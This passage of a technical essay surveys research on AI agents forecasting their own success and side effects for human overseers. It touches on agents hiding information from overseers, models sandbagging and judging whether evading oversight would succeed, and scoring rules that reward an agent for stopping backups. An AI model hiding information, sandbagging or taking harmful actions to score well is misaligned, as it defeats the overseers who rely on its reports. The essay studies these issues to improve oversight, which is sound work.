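where every term also depends on the task and on what has happened so far. A model built on the left-hand side picks an action and predicts what it will cause. A model built on the right-hand side imagines a future and then finds an action that would lead to it. The imagined future tells an overseer something about what the action is for, but it is a single forecast for the whole situation, so it does not help the overseer to compare one edit with another. Zhu also warns that no available action may be able to bring about the imagined future.

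### Letting the prediction error into the shared body

When a prediction head is wrong, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which measures how each weight in the network contributed to the error. The developer can use the gradient to update both the head and the shared body, or only the head.

If the gradient reaches the body, the body learns to keep information that the forecast needs, such as which job number belongs to the backup. Jaderberg and colleagues used auxiliary tasks for this purpose. But the action head uses the same body, so the training also changes the agent whose actions the overseer wants to forecast.

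If the gradient from the prediction loss stops at the prediction head, the policy learns as it would have without that head. The forecast can then use only the information that the body already keeps. If the body has dropped the job number because it does not affect page speed, the head can only predict how often backups usually continue. A poor forecast is some evidence that the agent lacks the information, although the head may be too small to extract it. A good forecast does not prove that the information affected the choice, because a large head might compute the effect from details in the body's output that the action head ignores.

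Another problem arises when a head predicts the network's own future internal state instead of an outside event. In Zhu's example, the network's body outputs the same numbers whatever its input, so its future state is perfectly predictable but the prediction carries no information.

A head's forecasts can also become outdated when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose that the coding agent used to switch the backup job off during an edit and on again afterwards, and the head learned to predict a new backup with 98 per cent probability. Further training then rewards shorter work, and the agent stops switching the job back on. The head's forecast is now wrong and improves only as new results come in. A head that learns as a running average with a rate of 0.1 would still give a 34 per cent chance of a backup after ten edits that all stopped the backups. Forecasts of the next observation do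 not have this problem, because they do not depend on what the agent does later. They can still become unreliable if the new policy takes the agent into situations that were rare in training.

### Handing the overseer the predictor

The overseer could also receive the network that makes the predictions and run it on any case. William Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* sketches an experiment of this kind. An agent has to rewrite some data so that it stays close to the original but no longer reveals a sensitive variable. The overseer gets the rewritten data and the variable's true value for half of the cases, and tries to predict it for the other half. The agent gets a higher reward when the overseer fails. But the agent also has the objective of hiding information about the variable in the rewritten data, and it trains its own network to read that information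 back out.

If the overseer had the agent's reading network, it could run the network to see how much information was still there. In Saunders's proposal, the agent gives the overseer a copy of this network with random noise added to its weights, and chooses how much noise to add. The experimenter can then measure the agent's honesty by the amount of noise, from none, which gives an exact copy, to enough to make the copy useless. Because the agent earns more when the overseer fails, it would probably learn to add a lot of noise unless something else rewards a clean copy. Saunders expected the setup to reproduce the informed oversight problem, with the agent finding ways to hide information that it can decode but the overseer cannot. The proposal reports no experiment.

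### Language models that learn to predict what comes back

Agents built on language models do not need a separate head, because the same output can produce both actions and predictions. A record of the agent's work alternates between its commands and the text that came back. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model only on the commands. Several teams have also trained it to predict the returned text, by minimising

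reinforcement learning loss + λ × prediction loss,

where λ sets how much the predictions count. The training run has already produced the text, so the extra cost is small.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that work in a command-line terminal, with λ fixed at 0.05. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PaW, which lowers λ as the agent's success rate rises. *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to predict the next observation and to infer which action caused a given change, and reduced the weights on both tasks to zero by the end of training. The table gives one result from each paper, as the percentage of tasks completed. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

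| Method | Test | Model | Reinforcement learning alone | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0 | Qwen3-14B | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| PaW | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| EnvRL | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 67.0 |

All three teams used small models and were trying to make agents more successful, whereas an overseer cares more about whether the predictions improved. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on 2,168 records of work by a different, stronger model, so that their agents could not rely on familiarity with their own habits. For Qwen3-14B, the prediction loss per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93 per cent instead of 79. On a set of less familiar tasks, the loss fell only from 0.39 to 0.31. Reinforcement learning alone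 made the agents more successful but barely changed the loss.

Putting more weight on prediction did not always improve performance. In Shrivastava and colleagues' runs, performance levelled off or fell when the weight, λ, was 0.1. At 0.2, some agents settled into actions that did nothing useful but produced easily predicted terminal output. Wang and colleagues found that raising their starting weight from 0.2 to 0.4 removed almost all of the gain on WebShop.

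The loss that produces the best agent can be a poor one for forecasts. Lu and colleagues first tried the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. Success on WebShop fell to 57.2 per cent, below the result without any prediction training. Returned text contains random strings and product codes, and under this loss the tokens to which the model gave a low probability have the most influence on training. They replaced it with 1 − p and ignored any token whose probability was already above 0.2. With the new loss, a token with a probability of 0.001 has about a thousandth of its former influence. This is useful for random product codes, but it also reduces the influence of an unexpected message such as "backup failed". The loss 1 − p has the same fault as the improper scoring rule 1 − |c − Y|, which rewards exaggeration. An overseer who wants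 calibrated probabilities would have to use a different loss and might get a less capable agent.

### Does the content of the predictions matter?

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents improve because they learn correct predictions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. In one condition, the model earned a reward for predictions close in meaning to the true next observation. In another, its predictions were compared with a real observation from an unrelated step. In a third, a coin toss decided the reward. Another language model then judged the predictions.

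| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Match with the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Match with an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on unrelated observations made far worse predictions than the original model but succeeded three times as often. In these tests, the game listed the available actions. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations solved 52.9 per cent of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 74.1 per cent for the agent trained on coin tosses. Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents considered more alternative actions and repeated themselves less, whatever the reward.

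Lu and colleagues ran a similar check with a different result. Success on ALFWorld was 77.9 per cent with correct pairs of actions and observations, 72.2 with shuffled pairs and 70.0 with no prediction training, so most of the gain depended on correct pairs. The baselines probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Lu and colleagues' agents learned from task rewards in every condition, so their baseline already included the general benefits of training, whereas Che and colleagues compared their agents with an untrained model. In both experiments, correct content added a few percentage points to success in a single attempt.

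For self-forecasts, the more important finding is that the agents' predictions were only loosely connected to their actions. Che and colleagues compared the agents trained on true and unrelated observations at 710 decision points. The two differed greatly in which observations they thought likely, but after reasoning they chose similar actions. In one episode, the agent trained on unrelated observations was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It reasoned that the microwave would not heat the apple, considered the stove, and then used the microwave anyway, which heated the apple. A reviewer who relied on the stated prediction would have expected the action to fail.

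Some designs try to tighten this connection by giving the agent a forecast before it acts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent that drafts an action, reads a prediction of the next state, and then revises the draft. The overseer could read the same prediction, though the agent may still ignore it. Developers have a reason to drop predictions once training ends, because they take time to generate. Zhu cites a robot-control model that learned to predict video frames and actions together, and performed competitively when it produced only the actions.

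### What these forecasts leave out

Most of these methods train the agent on the results of actions that it took. If the coding agent rarely removes scheduled jobs, it gets little practice at predicting what happens when it does. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on a wider range of actions. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent proposed several other actions, tried them, and learned to predict the results. An agent that books flights would learn, for example, which error message follows an invalid date. This also gives the agent practice at predicting the effects of alternatives that a reviewer might want to compare. But in a second stage of training the agent only imitated the expert, and nothing in that stage kept its predictions accurate. The same worry applies to Wang and colleagues' method, in which the weight on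 prediction reaches zero just as the policy reaches its final form.

A single predicted observation also hides uncertainty. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that, when predicting a user's reply, reasoned about several possibilities and then chose one. An overseer who read only the final prediction would not see the others.

The largest gap is that the method predicts only one step ahead, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. When the coding agent removes the backup job from the server's schedule, the command succeeds and the terminal typically prints nothing, so a perfect prediction of the next observation is an empty line. That prediction leaves out the later effects. The database has no new backup the next morning, and nobody needs one until the disk fails six months later.

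## Asking the model what will happen

A reviewer can also ask a language-model agent about effects that won't appear in the terminal output. Before approving the edit that removes job 14, the reviewer could ask, "How likely is it that a new backup will exist tomorrow morning?" This takes no extra training, and nobody has to think of backups until the edit is proposed. But the reviewer has to choose which copy of the model answers, when, and with what information.

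The method comes from research on answering factual questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. It also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would know it, a prediction it calls P(IK), for "I know". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents, whose tasks take many steps.

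### Who answers, and what they can see

The simplest way is to have the agent state a probability in its working session, either with each action or at the end of its run. The overseer can also open a new session with the same model, as a fresh copy of the agent, and show it some of the material.

| Who answers | What the answering model sees |
|---|---|
| The agent, with each action | The task, its own reasoning, its commands and their output so far |
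| A fresh copy, before the work | The task and the existing files |
| A fresh copy, during the work | The task and a record of the unfinished attempt |
| A fresh copy, after the work | The task and the finished change |
| A fresh copy told to find faults | The same as after the work, with different instructions |

A standard language model computes its internal state from the text in front of it, so a fresh copy that received exactly the agent's text, including its private reasoning, would be in the same state. In practice, copies differ from the agent because the overseer leaves some of that text out. If the coding agent opened the script behind job 14 early in its run, the script is still in its text when the reviewer asks about backups. A copy that receives only the edit has just the removed job number to go on, and would have to open the script on its own initiative. On the other hand,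 the copy starts without the agent's reasons for believing that the edit is fine.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the same difficulty for any model that predicts an action's effects. The state of a real system may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed prompt can omit the evidence that determines the effect and include a lot of irrelevant material. Kaddour and colleagues reduced this problem by letting their forecasters search the files.

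An overseer can also show the model its own past results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a record of graded tasks and the confidence the model stated for each. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The model then reads those cases and states a new probability, and the method averages the two numbers. Setting aside the 10 per cent of agent runs with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. In one example, an agent that ordered groceries was 90 per cent confident because every call had returned a success code, but it had left out the delivery slot, so the date defaulted to that same day. A record can correct this habit only if whoever graded the past runs checked the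 delivery date. Similarly, a record of page speeds would not help the coding agent predict a missing backup.

### Success forecasts on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these ways of asking. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and fresh copies of each model forecast whether its attempts would succeed. These copies could read files and search the project's history, but could not run code or change anything. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals after the AUROC figures where the paper gives them.

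| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast when told to find faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
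| AUROC when told to find faults | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The forecasts were far too high for every model and at both times. Across all methods, 62 per cent of the forecasts for failed attempts were at least 70 per cent, while only 11 per cent of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30 per cent. An overseer who let an agent proceed whenever its forecast was high would have approved most of the failures.

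For all three models, the forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the forecasters had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change draws attention to how plausible it looks and away from how hard the task is. One failed change was meant to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The copy asked beforehand put the chance of success at 45 per cent, because it was unsure of the setting's exact name in the underlying software. The copy that saw the finished change found its logic sound and put the chance at 82 per cent.

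However, none of these differences in AUROC is statistically significant. The intervals overlap heavily because 100 tasks yield only 22 successes for Gemini and 35 for GPT. In the table, only the interval for Claude with the fault-finding instruction lies entirely above 0.5. The experiment is strong evidence of overconfidence, but it does not establish when to ask the model for a prediction.

The models might have been overconfident because they were judging their own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's changes on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own changes an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave its own 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes, so judging their own work cannot be the main cause.

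The experiment dates from February 2026, and models released since then may solve more of these tasks or forecast better. It also used instructions alone, without training in forecasting.

### Telling the copy to look for faults

In the fault-finding condition, the forecaster saw the same finished change but had to search for bugs and ways it could fail before giving a probability. On a task about a missing field in a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The fault-finder read further and noticed that another function would still drop the field from the result. It gave 25 per cent, and the change did fail.

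With these instructions, the share of failures that received a forecast of at least 70 per cent fell from 72 to 45 per cent. The average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra searching raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Some of that improvement could occur without better judgement, because an instruction that lowers every forecast equally improves an overconfident model's calibration but not its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far forecasts dropped for successful and failed attempts.

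| Model | Drop for successes | Drop for failures | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

GPT's forecasts dropped by nearly the same amount for successes and failures, and its AUROC did not improve. Recalibrating its ordinary forecasts against known results worked much better than the new instructions. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for failures than for successes, as they would if their judgement had improved, but with p-values of 0.18 and 0.09, the difference could be due to chance.

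Asking several models the ordinary question would have given little protection. Before the work, the three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50 per cent for 87 per cent of the tasks, but they were right in only 13 per cent of those cases. They agreed mostly because they were all optimistic. With the fault-finding instructions, they agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right in 38 per cent of those.

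In the backup case, the instruction may matter for a different reason. A copy deciding whether the edit speeds up the site doesn't need to know what job 14 does, but a copy looking for anything that could go wrong might open the script. Kaddour and colleagues did not test this because they scored each change only on whether it solved its task.

### Forecasts while the agent works

An overseer who could spot a failing run halfway through could stop it before it did any damage. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also asked for forecasts after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps in each attempt. Average confidence fell from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT, from 87 to 67 for Gemini and from 58 to 17 for Claude, a pattern they call "cold feet". For GPT and Claude, the drop was almost no help in telling successful attempts from failed ones, because it was about the same for both. Claude's confidence fell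 slightly further on attempts that went on to succeed. Gemini's later forecasts may have contained some information, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and asked each model to estimate its own probability of success after every tool call. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC at first. Their confidence on tasks they failed then slowly caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

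Confidence during the work thus fell in one study and tended to rise in the other. An agent working on a task may see its own progress as a good sign, while a copy that looks at an unfinished attempt may judge it by what is missing. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models and tasks. In both studies, the agent's confidence halfway through was a poor basis for deciding whether to stop it.

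The record of a run can still contain signs of failure that the model does not use. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour often reveals, long before the run ends, whether it will succeed. Its forecaster, a set of decision trees trained on earlier runs, is much simpler than the agent.

### Do stated probabilities affect what the agent does?

Barkan and colleagues also tested forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks, a much larger sample than Kaddour and colleagues had. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's models improved from one version to the next. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its forecast.

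They then offered a model nine coding contracts, one after another, each paying a dollar if it succeeded and costing a dollar if it failed. The model had an even chance of being able to do each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Before each decision it stated its probability of success, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious but no better at recognising the tasks it could do.

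The models chose roughly as a rational decision-maker would if it believed the probabilities they stated. This is some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect what the models act on, and aren't just produced to answer the question. By contrast, Che and colleagues found that agents chose similar actions after learning very different predictions, though those agents were predicting the game's next message, not success. If a model acts on the probabilities it states, correcting them could improve its decisions as well as the overseer's.

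Better success forecasts also carry a risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model trying to hide its abilities by aiming for a low test score has to know which questions it can answer. A well-calibrated model could hit its target, while an overconfident one would miss more questions than it intended, which evaluators might notice. Knowing its own abilities would also help an agent judge whether an attempt to get around its overseer would work.

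### Forecasts of effects

There is much less evidence on how well agents predict the effects of their actions. The studies above cover well over a thousand coding tasks, and all of them score whether the task succeeded, but none scores an agent's prediction of what else its change would do. The closest test covers 67 prediction tasks on a single company's software platform.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. It contains more than 4,000 rules and 55 automated workflows that react to changes in the database. In one example, giving a user a fourth piece of equipment lowers the user's security clearance, and a second workflow then takes away any equipment the user is no longer cleared to have. The agent that assigned the equipment sees only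 a message that its action succeeded.

In the prediction tasks, the model had to list every change that an action would make to the database, giving the table, the column, the old value and the new value. The score is the number of changes that appear in both the predicted and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose an action makes ten changes and the model predicts four, of which three are right. Together the two lists contain eleven different changes, so the score is 3/11, or 27 per cent.

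GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models tested. They scored below 30 per cent, and even the best almost never predicted the full set of changes. They usually listed too few changes. For example, they predicted that creating a support request updates the table of requests but missed that it also updates a table of performance measurements. In one example log, a single operation produced 88 changes across four tables.

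The scoring may make the models look worse than they would to a human reader. A predicted change counts only if it matches exactly, and Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5 per cent of errors to models confusing readable names with the database's internal identifiers. A reviewer who read "user X loses a laptop" would understand it without the identifier. But exact matching doesn't explain the changes that the models left out, which are the ones a reviewer needs to hear about.

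The models could not see the rules and workflows that produced the hidden changes, so these results mostly measure ignorance, and dishonesty does not explain them. The models also did not choose the actions whose effects they predicted. In a separate set of 50 tasks where they did act, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the goal in 32 per cent of tasks, but did so without breaking a stated rule in only 4 per cent of tasks. These figures rose to 58 and 30 per cent when the agent could read a log of the database changes after each action, so missing information was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

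In *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a forecast before every tool call, and execution then confirms or refutes it. The agent predicts whether a test will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will finish without an error. It had already learned to write these forecasts from examples before reinforcement learning began, so the starting accuracy of 44 per cent reflects some practice. By the end of training, accuracy was 69 per cent. The forecasts cover only what a test or an exit code can show. When the coding agent removes job 14, it could correctly predict that the command will finish without an error and that all tests will pass, without predicting any other effect of the removal.

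Scoring predictions against the next observation can penalise a warning. Che and colleagues had a model compare each prediction with the text that the game returned next, and instructed it to mark a prediction incorrect if it added events. Under that rule, a coding agent that correctly predicted "no backup will run tonight" would get no credit, because the terminal prints nothing about tonight.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts collateral damage, defined as changes the agent made without authorisation, including in runs that completed their task. It does not measure whether the agent predicted the damage. Researchers could test this by asking the agent for a forecast before each run and comparing it with the recorded damage.

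Other teams train a separate model to forecast. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what a tool will return in seven kinds of environment, including the error message from a program that runs out of memory. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the results of machine-learning experiments before anyone runs them, including whether the program will crash. Its training data include failed runs, because a forecaster trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most in a search for good programs. A separate forecaster has no incentive to get the action approved, but it has to learn about the environment from its own data. It also lacks the information the acting agent has gathered unless the overseer provides it.

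### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An overseer would have little reason to ask an agent to forecast its own actions if any capable model that read the same material could forecast them equally well. The agent may have an advantage that researchers call privileged access, which is knowledge of its own behaviour that is not available to an outside observer.

Self-knowledge would help with only some forecasts of an action's effects. Suppose the coding agent switches off the backup job during an edit. Whether a backup exists tomorrow depends on whether the agent will remember to switch the job back on, and the agent might be the best judge of that. But the agent can't use self-knowledge to find out whether job 14 is the backup job, because that is a fact about the server.

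*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made the first strong claim that language models have privileged access. The researchers asked models hypothetical questions such as "If you had to continue this sentence, what would be the second character of your answer?", and could check each prediction by giving the model the sentence itself. Without further training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, and compared how well the two predicted the first model on datasets that neither had trained on.

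| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although they had not trained it on any questions about the change.

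Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then reads off the second character. That would also explain why the method failed for long outputs. Trained models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of their own response. An agent's run is much longer than a story. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when the two predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user questioned it. Llama was right in 74.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 76.5 per cent.

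Critics replied that models predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. They argued that a near-identical model would predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, and they found no advantage to self-prediction beyond this similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the exchange, interprets the results to mean that models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing.

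*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model has to describe its own state better than another model can from the same text. In the proposed experiment, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was high or low. Another model judges the same sentence, so any advantage the writer has must come from something other than the text. Overseers could run the same comparison on an agent's forecasts of its own effects by giving the agent's full record to a different model.

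*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict what it will do on related questions. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how editing a prompt would change their own behaviour. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Training on the results of such experiments made the models' predictions more accurate, even for prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues call this self-explanation, but do not claim that it relies on privileged access.

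Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models did things an overseer would care about, namely giving in to pressure, lying, breaking rules or cheating, in nine sets of tests. They then measured how well different predictions tracked how these rates varied between situations. The table gives the average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation.

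| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
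| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped models predict behavior, but a model had no advantage in predicting its own. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, almost all of the reliable variation between situations was specific to each model, so there were individual tendencies to predict. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. In the agent tests, the models saw only the opening situation, so their poor performance may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a long interaction.

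The models consistently gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points. An overseer who wants to know whether an edit might do damage may get a franker answer by asking what could happen if "an AI agent" submitted it. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour also worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 instead of 0.04.

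These studies measure different things. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short answers after heavy training, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested models without such training on behaviour in realistic situations, which is closer to what an overseer would ask. The evidence for privileged access in agents is weak so far. Much of what an agent knows about its edit comes from what it read during the work, and the overseer can give that record to another model. If the agent opened the script behind job 14, a second model could read the script in the record and warn that the backups will stop.

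## Rewarding the agent for accurate forecasts

Agents not trained to forecast are usually overconfident, and changing the question helps only a little. A developer could instead reward accuracy during training. The agent would state a probability with each action, a script would later check what happened, and the agent would get more reward the closer its forecast was to the outcome. But proper scoring rules reliably reward honesty only when the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Because an agent can, it may raise its score by forecasting better or by choosing actions whose effects are easier to forecast.

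### Predictable actions score best

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The person who hired the adviser follows the recommendation, sees what happens, and pays according to a formula fixed in advance, called a decision scoring rule. A coding agent that proposes an edit and forecasts its effects is in the same position as the adviser.

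Suppose the action can have m different outcomes and the adviser gives a probability for each. The version of the Brier score for several outcomes pays

2 × (probability given to the outcome that occurred) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities).

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to each of m outcomes equally often. An honest adviser gives each a probability of 1/m and expects to earn 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m. Another action always leads to the same bad outcome. The adviser gives that outcome a probability of 1 and earns 2 − 1 = 1. With ten possible outcomes, it earns ten times as much for recommending the bad action, so the payment leads it to do so even though its forecasts are honest.

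The same thing can happen with the backups. Suppose the coding agent again has to choose between compressing the site's images and removing the nightly job, and both are equally likely to make pages fast. The nightly job sometimes fails on its own, so if the agent keeps it, a new backup appears the next morning with probability 0.9. The developer rewards fast pages and adds a Brier score for the forecast "a new backup will exist tomorrow," hoping to protect the backups.

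| Edit | Expected reward for speed | Honest forecast of a new backup | Expected score for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the images | 0.9 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Remove the job | 0.9 | 0% | 1.00 |

The agent now earns more by stopping the backups, because a job that never runs is the easiest to predict. If the two edits are equally fast, removing the job scores higher at any positive weight on the forecast, so lowering the weight does not help. If compressing the images earned 0.01 more for speed, removing the job would still score higher at any weight above about 0.11. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more frequent whatever the reason for the score, so the agent doesn't need to notice any of this.

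Economists have studied the same problem in people. A prediction market pays traders whose bets come true. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) points out that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may give someone a reason to carry one out, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. In the paper's model, forecasters report first and can then act to change the odds. An agent in a long session could do this too, by forecasting that no backup will appear and later making sure that none does. Shi and colleagues worked out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such acts. In the worst case, a mechanism with this protection must pay more than one without it by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

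### What an adviser can be paid to reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a decision scoring rule proper if the adviser does best by forecasting honestly and recommending the action that is best for the person who hired it. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the only honest information about the action that such a rule can strictly reward is which action is best and its expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the person who hired the adviser, weighted by their probabilities. No proper rule can strictly reward an honest answer about the spread of outcomes or the probability of a particular one. The adviser has no reason to lie about these, so it might still answer honestly, but it gains nothing by getting them right. If it did, it would sometimes recommend a worse action whose outcomes were easier to forecast.

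A success forecast gets around this limit because, if the only outcomes are success, worth 1, and failure, worth 0, the expected utility is the probability of success. The limit usually still applies to effect forecasts. Suppose the company values fast pages at 1 and a loss of data at −10. Removing the nightly job makes pages fast for certain but has a 4 per cent chance of losing data, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Compressing the images has a 60 per cent chance of making pages fast and no risk to data, so its expected utility is also 0.6. A proper rule can reward the agent for reporting 0.6 in both cases, but a reviewer cannot tell from that number which edit puts the data at risk. Similarly, a reviewer cannot tell from an agent's value estimates which events they are based on.

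Rewarding an agent according to utility makes it take the risk to data into account only if someone subtracts 10 when data is lost. In the backup case, the loss happens six months later, long after training has moved on, so the reviewer still needs the separate probability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret proper rules as ways of giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. An adviser with a fixed share wants the project to go well, so it recommends the best action, but its share reveals nothing about how well it expects the project to go. To find out, one can sell shares at a rising price. When expected utility is always positive, the simplest such rule pays

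m × y − m²/2,

where m is now the expected utility that the adviser states and y is the utility that results. The adviser is in effect buying m shares that each pay y. The price of the next fraction of a share always equals the number already bought, so the total cost is m²/2. An adviser who thinks a share is worth 0.9 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.9. If it recommends an edit worth 0.9 and says so, it expects to earn 0.81 − 0.405 = 0.405. Claiming 1.0 for the same edit would earn 0.40, and honestly recommending an edit worth 0.6 would earn 0.18.

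In this interpretation, the adviser must never hold a negative number of shares, because it would then profit if the project failed. This rules out encouraging warnings by giving the agent a bonus whenever it warns of a side effect that then occurs. Such a bonus rewards the agent for damage, and if it were large enough, a harmful edit with a warning would earn more reward than a harmless edit.

Overseers can still use ordinary scoring for questions whose answers don't depend on the action. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the person who hired the adviser also observes some private evidence before acting. Adding a Brier score for predicting that evidence doesn't distort the recommendation, because no choice of action makes the evidence easier to predict. The coding agent could be asked, "Does job 14 create the database backup?" The answer is the same whichever edit the agent proposes, and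 a reviewer who knows it can work out what removing the job would do. But the developer has to choose the questions independently of the edits, because if each edit brought its own questions, the agent would again gain by choosing edits with easy ones.

### Training an agent on how its attempts end

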